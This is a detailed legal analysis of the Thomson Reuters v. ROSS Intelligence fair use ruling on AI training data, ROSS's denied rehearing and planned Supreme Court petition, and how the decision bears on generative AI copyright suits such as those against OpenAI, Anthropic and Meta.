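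Thomson Reuters could reply that ROSS reached the market with the help of copied material, and that nobody can know how well it would have done without that material. Because the defendant has to prove fair use, that uncertainty hurts ROSS. A narrow market for headnotes is also hard to measure because customers pay for Westlaw as a whole.

Bibas's other market, for training data, raised the familiar problem of circularity. The Authors Alliance cited decisions refusing to count lost licence fees for a transformative use, including one about concert posters reproduced in a book on the Grateful Dead. These cases are a good answer to owners who claim a fee for every possible use. But they apply only when a court has found the use transformative, so they were little help to ROSS after the panel called its use "minimally transformative at best".

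In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court said that juries may have to settle disputed facts, but that whether those facts add up to fair use is a legal question for judges. Most of the critics' objections are legal. They rarely deny that ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, but argue that this should matter less. ROSS argues similarly in its request for rehearing, saying that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360.

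### Professors, libraries and technology companies

Sag also joined a brief for ROSS with four other copyright professors, Edward Lee, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Rebecca Tushnet. Lee, Sag and colleagues (2025) told the court that they had no direct interest in the outcome. In *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, Tushnet (2025) summed up their position as "arguing that training is fair use". A member of the group put it more narrowly in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Just filed* (2025), stressing that ROSS had used a select number of headnotes and that its model produced no infringing output.

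The professors called Bibas's fair use analysis "unsound" and noted that he had ruled before *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, IPWatchdog reported. In those cases, two California judges found that training a generative model on books was highly transformative, which is good evidence that Bibas's approach to training was not the only reasonable one. But the *Bartz* judge also thought facts like ROSS's were different, which hurts ROSS. Thomson Reuters's May brief, Xira reports, quoted the judge's view that building a rival AI search tool for case law out of someone else's proprietary one "was not transformative".

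Sag had come close to drawing the same distinction. In his post on the earlier ruling, he wrote that Bibas had confused the first factor with the fourth. He saw no obvious difference between ROSS's training and the copying behind search engines or plagiarism checkers. He wrote that the real distinction, "if there is one", was that ROSS had used Westlaw to create a direct competitor, and he conceded that the finding on market harm might not be entirely unreasonable. Sag, who supported ROSS, therefore objected more to Bibas's reasons than to the possibility that ROSS should lose. The panel's opinion only partly resolves his objection, because it too treats competition as relevant to purpose.

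Libraries and technology companies also wanted Bibas reversed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) and allies including the Association of Research Libraries argued that ROSS's use was fair even if headnotes have some protection. Practice Source reported that they also argued that copyright doesn't stop anyone from building research tools out of judicial decisions. That is true, but Thomson Reuters never objected to ROSS's use of the decisions themselves. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2025) filed another brief for ROSS with Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. All three are trade groups backed by technology companies, some of which train AI on other people's work, so they had an interest in a broad fair use defence. Like the professors, these groups wrote about Bibas's ruling in September 2025, before the panel gave its narrower explanation.

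### What researchers have to fear

The Authors Alliance was most worried about its own members. Some of them do text and data mining, using software to find patterns in large collections of writing. For example, a historian might copy thousands of old novels to count how often a word appears. Universities also train AI systems that don't generate content, in fields from the humanities to medicine. The Authors Alliance said this research depends on "the very same fair use rationale" as ROSS's defence.

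Most of this research should survive the ruling. The historian isn't selling novels, and a chart of word frequencies doesn't replace reading one. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit had "no doubt" that a tool for making such charts had a transformative purpose. The panel relied on a commercial use, a highly similar purpose and direct competition, and this research usually involves none of these. The same goes for two more of the Authors Alliance's examples, a student who copies out a page while drafting a paper and a designer who copies a political photograph to make a parody.

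A harder case is a university team that uses a commercial publisher's summaries to train a free search engine for medical papers. The team makes no money and displays none of the summaries, but it and the publisher both want to help doctors find papers. If hospitals cancel their subscriptions, the publisher could quote much of the panel's reasoning against the university. The lack of profit would help the university a good deal, but the two purposes would still be similar.

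The ruling could also discourage researchers who would win in court. The Authors Alliance had asked for a clear statement that training an AI system is transformative, warning that uncertainty "could stall entire fields of inquiry" without one. That seems exaggerated, since text mining developed without such a statement. But university lawyers often have to approve a project before it starts, and a cautious lawyer may now read "minimally transformative at best" as a comment on AI training in general, although the panel was describing what ROSS did.

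## ROSS's request for a full-court rehearing and its plan to go to the Supreme Court

After a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit ruled against it, ROSS asked the full court to rehear the appeal. The court refused on 2 December 2026. ROSS's lawyers say the company will now ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

### How the two kinds of review work

In a rehearing en banc, an appeals court's active judges reconsider a decision made by a three-judge panel. A majority of the eligible judges must vote to grant the rehearing. Under the federal appellate rules, these rehearings are "not favored". Besides arguing that the panel was wrong, the losing side has to claim in its petition that the decision conflicts with one from the same court, another appeals court or the Supreme Court, or that the case raises a question of exceptional importance.

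The Third Circuit has 14 active seats. Bibas holds one, but he couldn't vote on ROSS's petition because federal law bars judges from hearing appeals from their own rulings. If the other 13 seats were filled and no other judge stepped aside, ROSS needed seven votes. One of the remaining judges was Montgomery-Reeves, who had written the opinion ROSS was challenging.

The Third Circuit usually rehears only a few cases a year en banc, meaning before the full court. When another appeals court agreed in June 2026 to rehear a copyright case about tattoo artist Kat Von D's tattoo of Miles Davis, Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) treated it as a rare event. That court planned to reconsider its own long-standing test for infringement. Courts often use en banc review to reconsider precedent because a panel normally can't overrule its court's earlier decisions. ROSS, by contrast, did not obviously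 need to overturn any old Third Circuit precedent.

Certiorari is the Supreme Court's agreement to review a lower court's decision, and four of the nine justices have to vote for it. The Court gets roughly 4,000 petitions a year and hears about 60 cases. Most petitions come from prisoners and others who can't afford the filing fee. The Court grants about 4% of the petitions that come with a fee. Under its rules, the Court looks for "compelling reasons", such as a disagreement among appeals courts or an important, unsettled question of federal law. The justices rarely take a case just to correct "the misapplication of a properly stated rule of law".

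Both courts can refuse without giving reasons, and a refusal doesn't mean that the judges agree with the decision below.

### From the ruling to the denial

ROSS first said, "We intend to seek review by the Supreme Court", in a statement that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World published on 2 October, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). PayAuthors is a website that tracks copyright suits against AI companies.

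Five days later, ROSS told the Third Circuit that it would seek a rehearing en banc. The petition was due on 13 October, 14 days after the ruling, and ROSS asked for another 21 days. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) summarises the motion, in which ROSS said that the opinion was "the first appellate case to address" whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, and that the issues were complex. Thomson Reuters did not oppose the delay. On 13 October the court's clerk moved the deadline to 3 November, as reported in PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026).

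ROSS could have gone straight to the Supreme Court without asking for a rehearing. But a rehearing petition is short, with a limit of 3,900 words, and filing one gives a party more time to petition the Supreme Court. A party has 90 days to petition for certiorari, and a timely rehearing request restarts that period from the day the appeals court rules on the request. Without one, ROSS's deadline would have been 28 December 2026.

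The Third Circuit denied the petition on Wednesday 2 December, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the technology news site Paktechstan. The report gives the docket number but doesn't quote the order or mention a dissent. A written dissent would have been useful to ROSS, which could have shown the justices that a Third Circuit judge thought the case deserved another look.

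### What ROSS argued in its petition

ROSS told the full court that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", Law360 reported.

On originality, ROSS had wanted the court to ask how much a headnote adds to the judge's words rather than what choices the editor made. On fair use, it had wanted the court to consider the purpose of the copying rather than that of the finished product, and the market for headnotes rather than the market for legal research.

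It made sense for ROSS to challenge the panel's legal test rather than how it weighed the evidence. The panel had plenty of evidence that ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, and a full court has little reason to rehear a case just to weigh that evidence again. If the legal test was wrong, much of the evidence about advertisements and prices would matter less, and the same mistake could affect other cases. But ROSS and the panel disagreed partly about how to describe the facts, and it isn't clear from *Warhol* which description a court should use.

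ROSS's best chance of showing a conflict inside the Third Circuit was probably *ASTM v. UpCodes*, the April decision in favour of a company that had posted building standards online. *Thomson Reuters, ROSS Intelligence disagree on meaning of Third Circuit's ASTM* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) called it "pretty remarkable" that the court had two fair use appeals about AI legal research tools in one year. One startup won and the other lost, an apparent inconsistency that the full court might want to fix. However, the two results are fairly easy to reconcile, because the standards that UpCodes copied were part of the law and headnotes are not. The panel in ROSS's case also knew about *UpCodes*, having ordered both sides to write about it before ruling.

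Faisal doesn't mention a response from Thomson Reuters or any amicus brief supporting the petition. The lack of a response would be normal, because the appellate rules bar the winning side from answering such a petition unless the court asks for a response, which it ordinarily does before granting one. Faisal writes that Thomson Reuters had not commented publicly on the denial beyond the court record.

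### What ROSS's lawyer said after the denial

Yaira Dubin of the law firm Gibson Dunn spoke for ROSS after the denial. According to Faisal, she said the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability and confirmed that ROSS would petition the Supreme Court.

The size of ROSS's potential liability depends on how courts count works. Statutory damages normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each of the 2,243 headnotes is a separate work, the normal range is about $1.7 million to $67 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement is about $336 million. If they all belong to one compilation, ROSS would owe at most $150,000.

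Dubin is right that a developer without a fair use defence could face enormous damages. For one that trains on a million registered books, the minimum of $750 per book comes to $750 million. But the ruling does not take the defence away from AI developers generally, if that is what she means, since the panel ruled on a direct competitor whose AI was not generative. As a lawyer about to petition the Supreme Court, she has a reason to describe the ruling broadly.

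### The Supreme Court timetable

The 90-day deadline, counted from 2 December, is 2 March 2027. A justice can extend it by up to 60 days for good cause, to about the start of May. ROSS had not yet filed its petition when Faisal wrote on 3 December.

Thomson Reuters will then have 30 days to respond, though it can ask for more time or waive its response. The justices usually fill their calendar for a term by about mid-January, so even if ROSS files early, they would probably not hear the case before the term that starts in October 2027. A decision could come as late as the summer of 2028.

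The justices may also ask for the views of the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court. This often adds several months. ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicted in the headline of its October post that everyone would be watching the Solicitor General's position. The government has interests in both AI development and copyright, so its advice is hard to predict. While the appeal was pending, ROSS pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement about AI. Thomson Reuters answered that the statement did not support ROSS's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

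Meanwhile, the case can go back to Bibas. Under the appellate rules, the Third Circuit returns a case to the trial court seven days after it denies rehearing, which here would be 9 December. ROSS can ask the Third Circuit to wait while it petitions the Supreme Court, but it must show good cause and that its petition will raise a substantial question. Without that delay, ROSS could be preparing for a trial over the remaining headnotes while the justices decide whether to hear the case.

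### Whether the Supreme Court is likely to take the case

ROSS's main advantage is the importance of the question. Fair use is an issue in most of the copyright suits against AI companies. The Supreme Court has decided only about half a dozen fair use cases since 1984 and has never considered AI training.

ROSS has also tried to connect its case with national security. In a letter on 12 March 2026, it told the Third Circuit that the government "heavily relies on AI models", which need training data. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that the letter pointed to new filings by Anthropic in its suit against the Defense Department. ROSS argued that these filings confirmed that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. The government probably has a lot at stake in how courts treat general AI models, but that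 doesn't mean it has much at stake in a closed search engine that learned from one publisher's headnotes. The panel answered this kind of argument by calling the dispute an ordinary copyright case.

The Supreme Court often declines cases that raise important questions. In March 2026 it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a computer scientist sought copyright for a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own. *The Final Word?* (Schneider, 2026) described the refusal as the end of Thaler's efforts, at least for now. Like ROSS's question, Thaler's question of whether an AI can be an author was new and drew wide attention. But it was easier than ROSS's, so the refusal is only weak evidence of how the justices will treat a petition about AI training.

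ROSS's bigger problem is the lack of a clear conflict between courts. It has emphasised that the Third Circuit's opinion is the first from an appeals court on AI training and fair use, which makes the case sound important but also means that no other appeals court had reached a different answer. Two California trial judges were more favourable to AI training, but the Supreme Court gives little weight to conflicts with trial courts.

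ROSS could describe the conflict more broadly, arguing that the Ninth Circuit excused private copying by a competitor in *Sony v. Connectix* and that the Third Circuit has now refused to do so. Thomson Reuters would reply that Connectix, unlike ROSS, had no other way to reach the unprotected material. That reply doesn't remove every tension between the decisions, but it gives the justices a good reason to wait for a clearer disagreement, perhaps in a case about a chatbot.

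The case is also unfinished. ROSS Intelligence's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (2025) brought it to the Third Circuit while thousands of headnotes still awaited trial and damages were undecided. Supreme Court justices often prefer to wait for a final judgment, since a trial or settlement can make their review unnecessary, and a defendant that loses at trial can raise the same legal questions later.

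*Google v. Oracle* suggests that this doesn't rule out Supreme Court review. The Court declined to hear that case in 2015. By then, the appeals court had ruled that Oracle's code was copyrightable, but had sent fair use back for a second trial because the first jury couldn't agree on it. The Court agreed to hear the case in 2019, after the appeals court had rejected Google's fair use defence, even though there had still been no trial on damages. The Solicitor General had advised against review both times. ROSS's case looks more like Google's in 2019 than in 2015, because the Third Circuit has ruled on both copyrightability and fair use.

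The facts of ROSS's case could help or hurt it at the Supreme Court. Nobody claims that ROSS's search results infringed anything or that it trained on pirated books, so the justices could decide whether copying for training is fair use without examining what a chatbot's output repeats. But ROSS competed directly with Thomson Reuters and didn't make generative AI, so a decision might leave the biggest AI companies' questions open. To answer those questions, the justices would have to write about generative systems in a case where nobody had gathered evidence about them.

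The case for review also puts both sides in odd positions. ROSS will want the justices to see the ruling as a threat to all AI developers, which is close to how the Copyright Alliance reads it. Thomson Reuters asked the Third Circuit for a narrow ruling and will probably say it got one. Companies such as OpenAI have reason to agree with Thomson Reuters, since a narrow ruling is easier to distinguish in their own trials. They might still support ROSS's petition, but they might also prefer that the Supreme Court's first case on AI training not be about a startup that advertised itself as a replacement for the service whose text it had used.

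ROSS's chances of Supreme Court review are probably a good deal better than the usual 4%, because the subject is so important and the justices have taken unfinished fair use cases before. They still seem more likely to refuse, mainly because they can wait for other appeals courts to rule.

### Why a company that closed in 2021 is still in court

Closing a service doesn't end a lawsuit against the company that ran it. If ROSS stopped defending itself, Thomson Reuters could ask for judgment on the remaining claims without winning them at trial. But a Supreme Court victory for ROSS on fair use could end most of those claims, including those over thousands of headnotes that no jury has considered.

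Avoiding damages doesn't fully explain why ROSS is continuing the case, because a company with no product may have little money for Thomson Reuters to collect. When ROSS chose its lawyers for the Third Circuit appeal in 2025, a press release from Pillsbury, one of its law firms, included a statement that the decision would have "massive implications not just for our company". The statement may well be sincere. The founders also blamed the cost of the lawsuit for the company's closure, and a win would support their view that Thomson Reuters had no right to stop them.

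Thomson Reuters also has reasons to continue the case even though ROSS can no longer take its customers. Lawyers who buy Westlaw now have many AI research tools to choose from, and the ruling gives the makers of those tools a reason not to train on its headnotes. If Thomson Reuters dropped the case while ROSS was seeking review, it would risk losing a precedent worth far more to it than anything ROSS could pay.

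## Whether the ruling reaches generative AI

The ruling binds federal trial judges in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, and later three-judge panels of the same appeals court. Judges elsewhere may adopt or reject its reasoning, and the best-known suits against makers of generative AI are all outside the Third Circuit. In April 2026, *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) predicted decisive motions that year in the suits against OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and NVIDIA. The table lists these suits and the two main music cases.

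| Suit | Trial court | Appeals court above it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft | Manhattan | Second Circuit |
| Writers and illustrators against Google | Northern California | Ninth Circuit |
| Artists against Stability AI and other makers of image generators | Northern California | Ninth Circuit |
| Authors against NVIDIA | Northern California | Ninth Circuit |
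| Music publishers against Anthropic, over lyrics | Northern California | Ninth Circuit |
| Record labels against Suno | Massachusetts | First Circuit |

Two large cases started in Delaware. Getty Images sued Stability AI there in 2023, but dropped the suit and refiled in California in 2025 after a long dispute over jurisdiction. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and IGN, sued OpenAI in Delaware in April 2025, and the judges who combine similar federal cases sent its suit to Judge Stein in Manhattan. Under Second Circuit precedent, a judge who receives a case this way applies his own circuit's reading of federal law. The ROSS decision would bind the court only if Ziff Davis's case went back to Delaware for trial, and even then Judge Stein's earlier rulings would normally stand.

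New suits could change this. Copyright owners filed eight AI cases in November 2026 alone (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*). Many AI companies are Delaware corporations, so owners can usually sue them there, and the ruling gives them a reason to. The developer can ask to move the case to California, where its engineers and records probably are. If the case stays, the judge will have to decide whether a chatbot is enough like ROSS's search engine for the ruling to control the result. Montgomery-Reeves made that similarity easier to contest by pointing out that ROSS's AI was not generative.

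### Four differences between ROSS and a generative model

Unlike ROSS's engine, a generative model writes its own text. This helps developers on the first fair use factor, but it also creates a risk that ROSS did not face, because a language model can sometimes repeat its training text. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles. The Times may therefore be able to show a court infringing output, whereas Thomson Reuters had to make its case without any infringing search results.

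The second difference, how directly the product competes with the copied work, also mostly helps developers. ROSS had one obvious rival, Westlaw, and some Westlaw customers switched. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers in the OpenAI litigation are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. Nobody can show such direct competition for each of those works, as Thomson Reuters did for Westlaw, so the publishers have to argue about whole products or whole categories of writing.

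A newspaper has a better chance than most copyright owners of defeating a fair use defense, because a chatbot that looks up the day's articles can draw away the newspaper's readers. But those articles weren't in the chatbot's training data. Looking them up is a separate act of copying, and a court could rule that it isn't fair use while still allowing the training.

Training a language model requires other people's writing, whereas ROSS could have built its product without the headnotes. This difference helps AI developers, but a model needs a great deal of text and hardly ever any particular book. A novelist can argue that OpenAI would have lost nothing by leaving hers out, and OpenAI can reply that if every author won with this argument, it would have very little left to train on. Both are right, and the older cases don't settle which view a court should take. In *Sega v. Accolade*, for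 example, the court had no reason to consider copying from millions of owners at once.

The last difference, in the market for licences, helps copyright owners. Thomson Reuters had refused to sell ROSS a licence, while many publishers and record labels now sell licences to AI companies. Sag replied in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for songs through the licensing body ASCAP, but "simply won't scale into the billions". He does see a market developing for access to a few concentrated sources such as Reddit.

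Sag is probably right that no developer could license everything on the open web, but that doesn't explain why a developer shouldn't pay a publisher that has a large archive and a price list.

### The two California decisions

In June 2025, before the Third Circuit ruled, two federal judges in San Francisco decided cases on generative AI training in favour of developers, within two days of each other.

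In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors sued over the training of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and called the technology "spectacularly" transformative. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded millions of other books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, including books it might never use for training. Alsup doubted that fair use could excuse this and sent the claim to trial. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, according to Dunning and Bepko. Because of the settlement, the Ninth Circuit would not review Alsup's reasoning about training in that case.

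The authors had argued that Claude would cause "an explosion of works" competing with theirs. Alsup answered that copyright law doesn't recognise competition from non-infringing output as a harm. PYMNTS reports that he compared the complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates competition.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also called the training "highly transformative", but he was much more worried than Alsup about market harm. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate sites, but Chhabria thought the source made little difference because the use was transformative and the authors had not shown harm. He rejected their claim to lost licence fees, reasoning that copyright gives authors no right to control the market for a transformative use. Alsup rejected a similar claim. Both California judges thus disagree with Bibas, who counted a potential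 market for training data against ROSS.

Chhabria accepted that market dilution could often defeat fair use, because AI might "flood the market" with books and leave people less reason to write them. The authors lost because they had barely argued the point and had no evidence for it. He stressed that his ruling covered only the 13 authors who sued and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. Developers won both cases, but Chhabria's opinion explains in some detail how a well-prepared plaintiff could win a future one.

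The Third Circuit's approach to purpose is largely consistent with *Kadrey*. Like the panel, Chhabria considered what the finished product was for, and he noted that Llama could edit an email, translate an excerpt or write a skit. So a judge can use the panel's method and still find a general chatbot highly transformative. The method hurts developers mainly when their product serves the same purpose as the works it was trained on.

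The panel's result on market harm is hard to reconcile with Alsup's reasoning. ROSS's output copied nothing from the headnotes, yet ROSS lost, partly because it competed with Westlaw. If non-infringing output could never cause relevant harm, Westlaw's lost customers should not have mattered. This is probably the decision's best support for Madigan's view that generative AI defendants should worry. A court that follows the panel can't dismiss the authors' complaint merely because a chatbot's novels don't copy anyone's sentences.

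The authors would still have to show that dilution harmed their own books, and the ruling doesn't help them do that.

By late October 2026, the two California decisions were still the main ones on generative AI training. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the OpenAI litigation on 29 October, Sag (2026) counted two trial courts that had found it fair to train a language model on books. On 5 November, Williams (2026) wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had not settled the question.

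### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September, four weeks before the Third Circuit ruled, the Trump administration sided with the developers in the OpenAI litigation. It filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which urged Judge Stein to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted texts breaks copyright law. Federal law lets the department file such a statement in any pending case without the court's permission. It appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. In a post, Sag called the statement a huge victory for OpenAI but pointed out that the judge is free to ignore it.

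The department mainly argued that training and output are separate uses and that a court should judge each one separately. On this view, training doesn't show the public anything, so a training copy can't replace a book or an article. If a chatbot later repeats an article, the newspaper can sue over that output, but the output doesn't affect whether the training was fair. The department also argued that output that competes with an article causes no relevant harm unless it closely resembles the article's protected expression.

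For the same reasons, the U.S. Department of Justice called Chhabria's reasoning on dilution "deeply flawed". It gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. If training and later writing were a single use, the department argued, she would have owed Hemingway something for every piece she published. The example is a good objection to treating all influence as copying, but it doesn't really answer Chhabria's concern about the volume of work a model can produce. The department responded to that concern by saying that a change in technology this large is a matter for Congress.

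The federal government has not been consistent. The Copyright Office's 2025 report, which Madigan cites, endorsed market dilution as a possible harm. The U.S. Department of Justice told Judge Stein that the report deserves no deference and called its reasoning "threadbare".

By 4 September, ROSS had sent the Third Circuit a letter about the statement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States’ Statement of Interest* (2026). The appellate rules allow a party to point out important new authorities after the briefs are in, but limit the letter to 350 words. Thomson Reuters answered that the statement did not support ROSS's defence, Law360 reported.

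Both sides had arguments they could use. The argument about separate uses suits ROSS very well. So does the department's warning that licence fees would protect the largest technology companies and established publishers from smaller competitors, since ROSS was a startup.

But the department wrote about large language models and never mentioned ROSS. It found training transformative because building "an intelligent, interactive model" has a different purpose from writing that entertains or educates readers. That argument is much harder to make for a legal search engine, since lawyers also use the summaries to search for law. The department ended by acknowledging that fair use depends on the facts of each case, which is close to what Thomson Reuters had argued to the Third Circuit.

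The panel's ruling is hard to reconcile with the department's central argument. Under the strict separation the department proposed, ROSS's advertisements, prices and new customers would have had little to do with whether its training was fair, but the panel treated them as important. Judge Stein therefore has different guidance from a federal appeals court and the Justice Department about what to consider, and he doesn't have to follow either.

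The statement may matter less in the music cases. Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI in a key fair use case* considered what it means for the suits against Anthropic and Suno. The department confined its argument to written works. Anthropic can use most of that argument because song lyrics are text, but Suno trained on recordings.

### How parties in other cases have used the ruling

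The OpenAI litigation is the first big test. It combines about a dozen suits, including those by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. He had not yet ruled when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

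Two of the briefs come from people who took opposite sides in ROSS's appeal, and neither puts much emphasis on the ruling. The Copyright Alliance's brief cites it on a single page, and not in the separate part on the reverse engineering cases, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*. This is a little surprising, because ROSS's side had relied on those cases and lost. An advocate who thought the ruling had seriously weakened the reverse engineering cases would normally tell the judge.

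Sag, who had supported ROSS, also cited the ruling, on one page of a brief that supported neither party but argued that OpenAI's training was highly transformative. In the heading above the citation, he allows that "lawful access" to training material may sometimes matter to the fourth factor. He may have been thinking of how ROSS got Westlaw's text through a contractor after Thomson Reuters had turned it down. If so, he was suggesting a narrow reading, in which the ruling is partly about how ROSS obtained the headnotes and less about training itself.

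The technology industry has turned its attention to the OpenAI litigation. On 3 November, CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) called that litigation the "latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the question of training. CCIA, a trade group, had filed a brief for ROSS, which lost, so it had reason to play down the decision. Still, few people on either side seem to think the Third Circuit has answered the question for chatbots.

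### What copyright lawyers expected

Some outside lawyers anticipated the result. After the June hearing, Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reported "meaningful skepticism" among the judges that a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use.

The day before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed some of the same differences between ROSS's case and those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and added that the headnotes were not very creative. But Jahner thought the judges' treatment of market impact could matter for the other cases, because all of them involve a dispute over which market to examine. His prediction has held up fairly well, since the panel's willingness to count lost customers is the part of the ruling that plaintiffs can most easily use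 in other cases.

Dunning and Bepko, writing before the ruling, expected Judge Stein to rely mainly on the Second Circuit's own decisions, especially the Google Books case and *Romanova v. Amilus*. They read *Romanova* as emphasising one kind of market harm, in which the new use makes the original's protected expression available to the public. On that reading, ROSS might have had a better chance in the Second Circuit than in the Third, though Thomson Reuters would have cited the Second Circuit's ruling against Texaco's internal photocopying.

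The ruling may meet the most resistance in the court where copyright owners most want to use it. Lawyers told Law360 to expect an almost immediate test of its reasoning, and the briefs in New York arrived within a month. But because the judge there has so much precedent from his own circuit, the result may reveal little about how the ruling would fare elsewhere, such as in Massachusetts.

### Which rulings would show who was right

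The Copyright Alliance and the Authors Alliance disagree about whether the Third Circuit got fair use right, but both think the decision could affect many other cases. If courts keep distinguishing it as a dispute between two legal research companies, both groups will have overestimated its effect, and the narrow reading in Thomson Reuters's appeal brief will have been accurate.

A ruling against the maker of a general chatbot would support Madigan most clearly if it relied on the Third Circuit's treatment of purpose or competition. Judge Stein would be applying the panel's reasoning to generative AI, as Madigan predicted, if he held that the purpose of training is the purpose of the product and that ChatGPT competes with newspapers even when it copies none of their sentences. He could rule against OpenAI without the ROSS decision if he relied instead on ChatGPT's repeating news articles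 or on where OpenAI got its books, so such a ruling would support Madigan less.

A win for Suno would count against Madigan's argument, because it would mean the ruling had not carried over to one of the generative products that most resemble ROSS's. A loss would be weaker evidence, since a court could rule against a music generator under the panel's approach without addressing chatbots.

The Authors Alliance's fear for researchers would be confirmed if a court used the ruling against someone who copied in private and wasn't selling a rival product, such as a university research team. If courts keep excusing that sort of copying, the ruling will have done little damage to fair use, however much it costs AI companies.

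None of these cases would test Hansen's complaint about merger, since a novel or a song can clearly be expressed in many ways. To test it, another appeals court would have to decide whether a few alternative wordings are enough to make a short, accurate summary like a headnote copyrightable.
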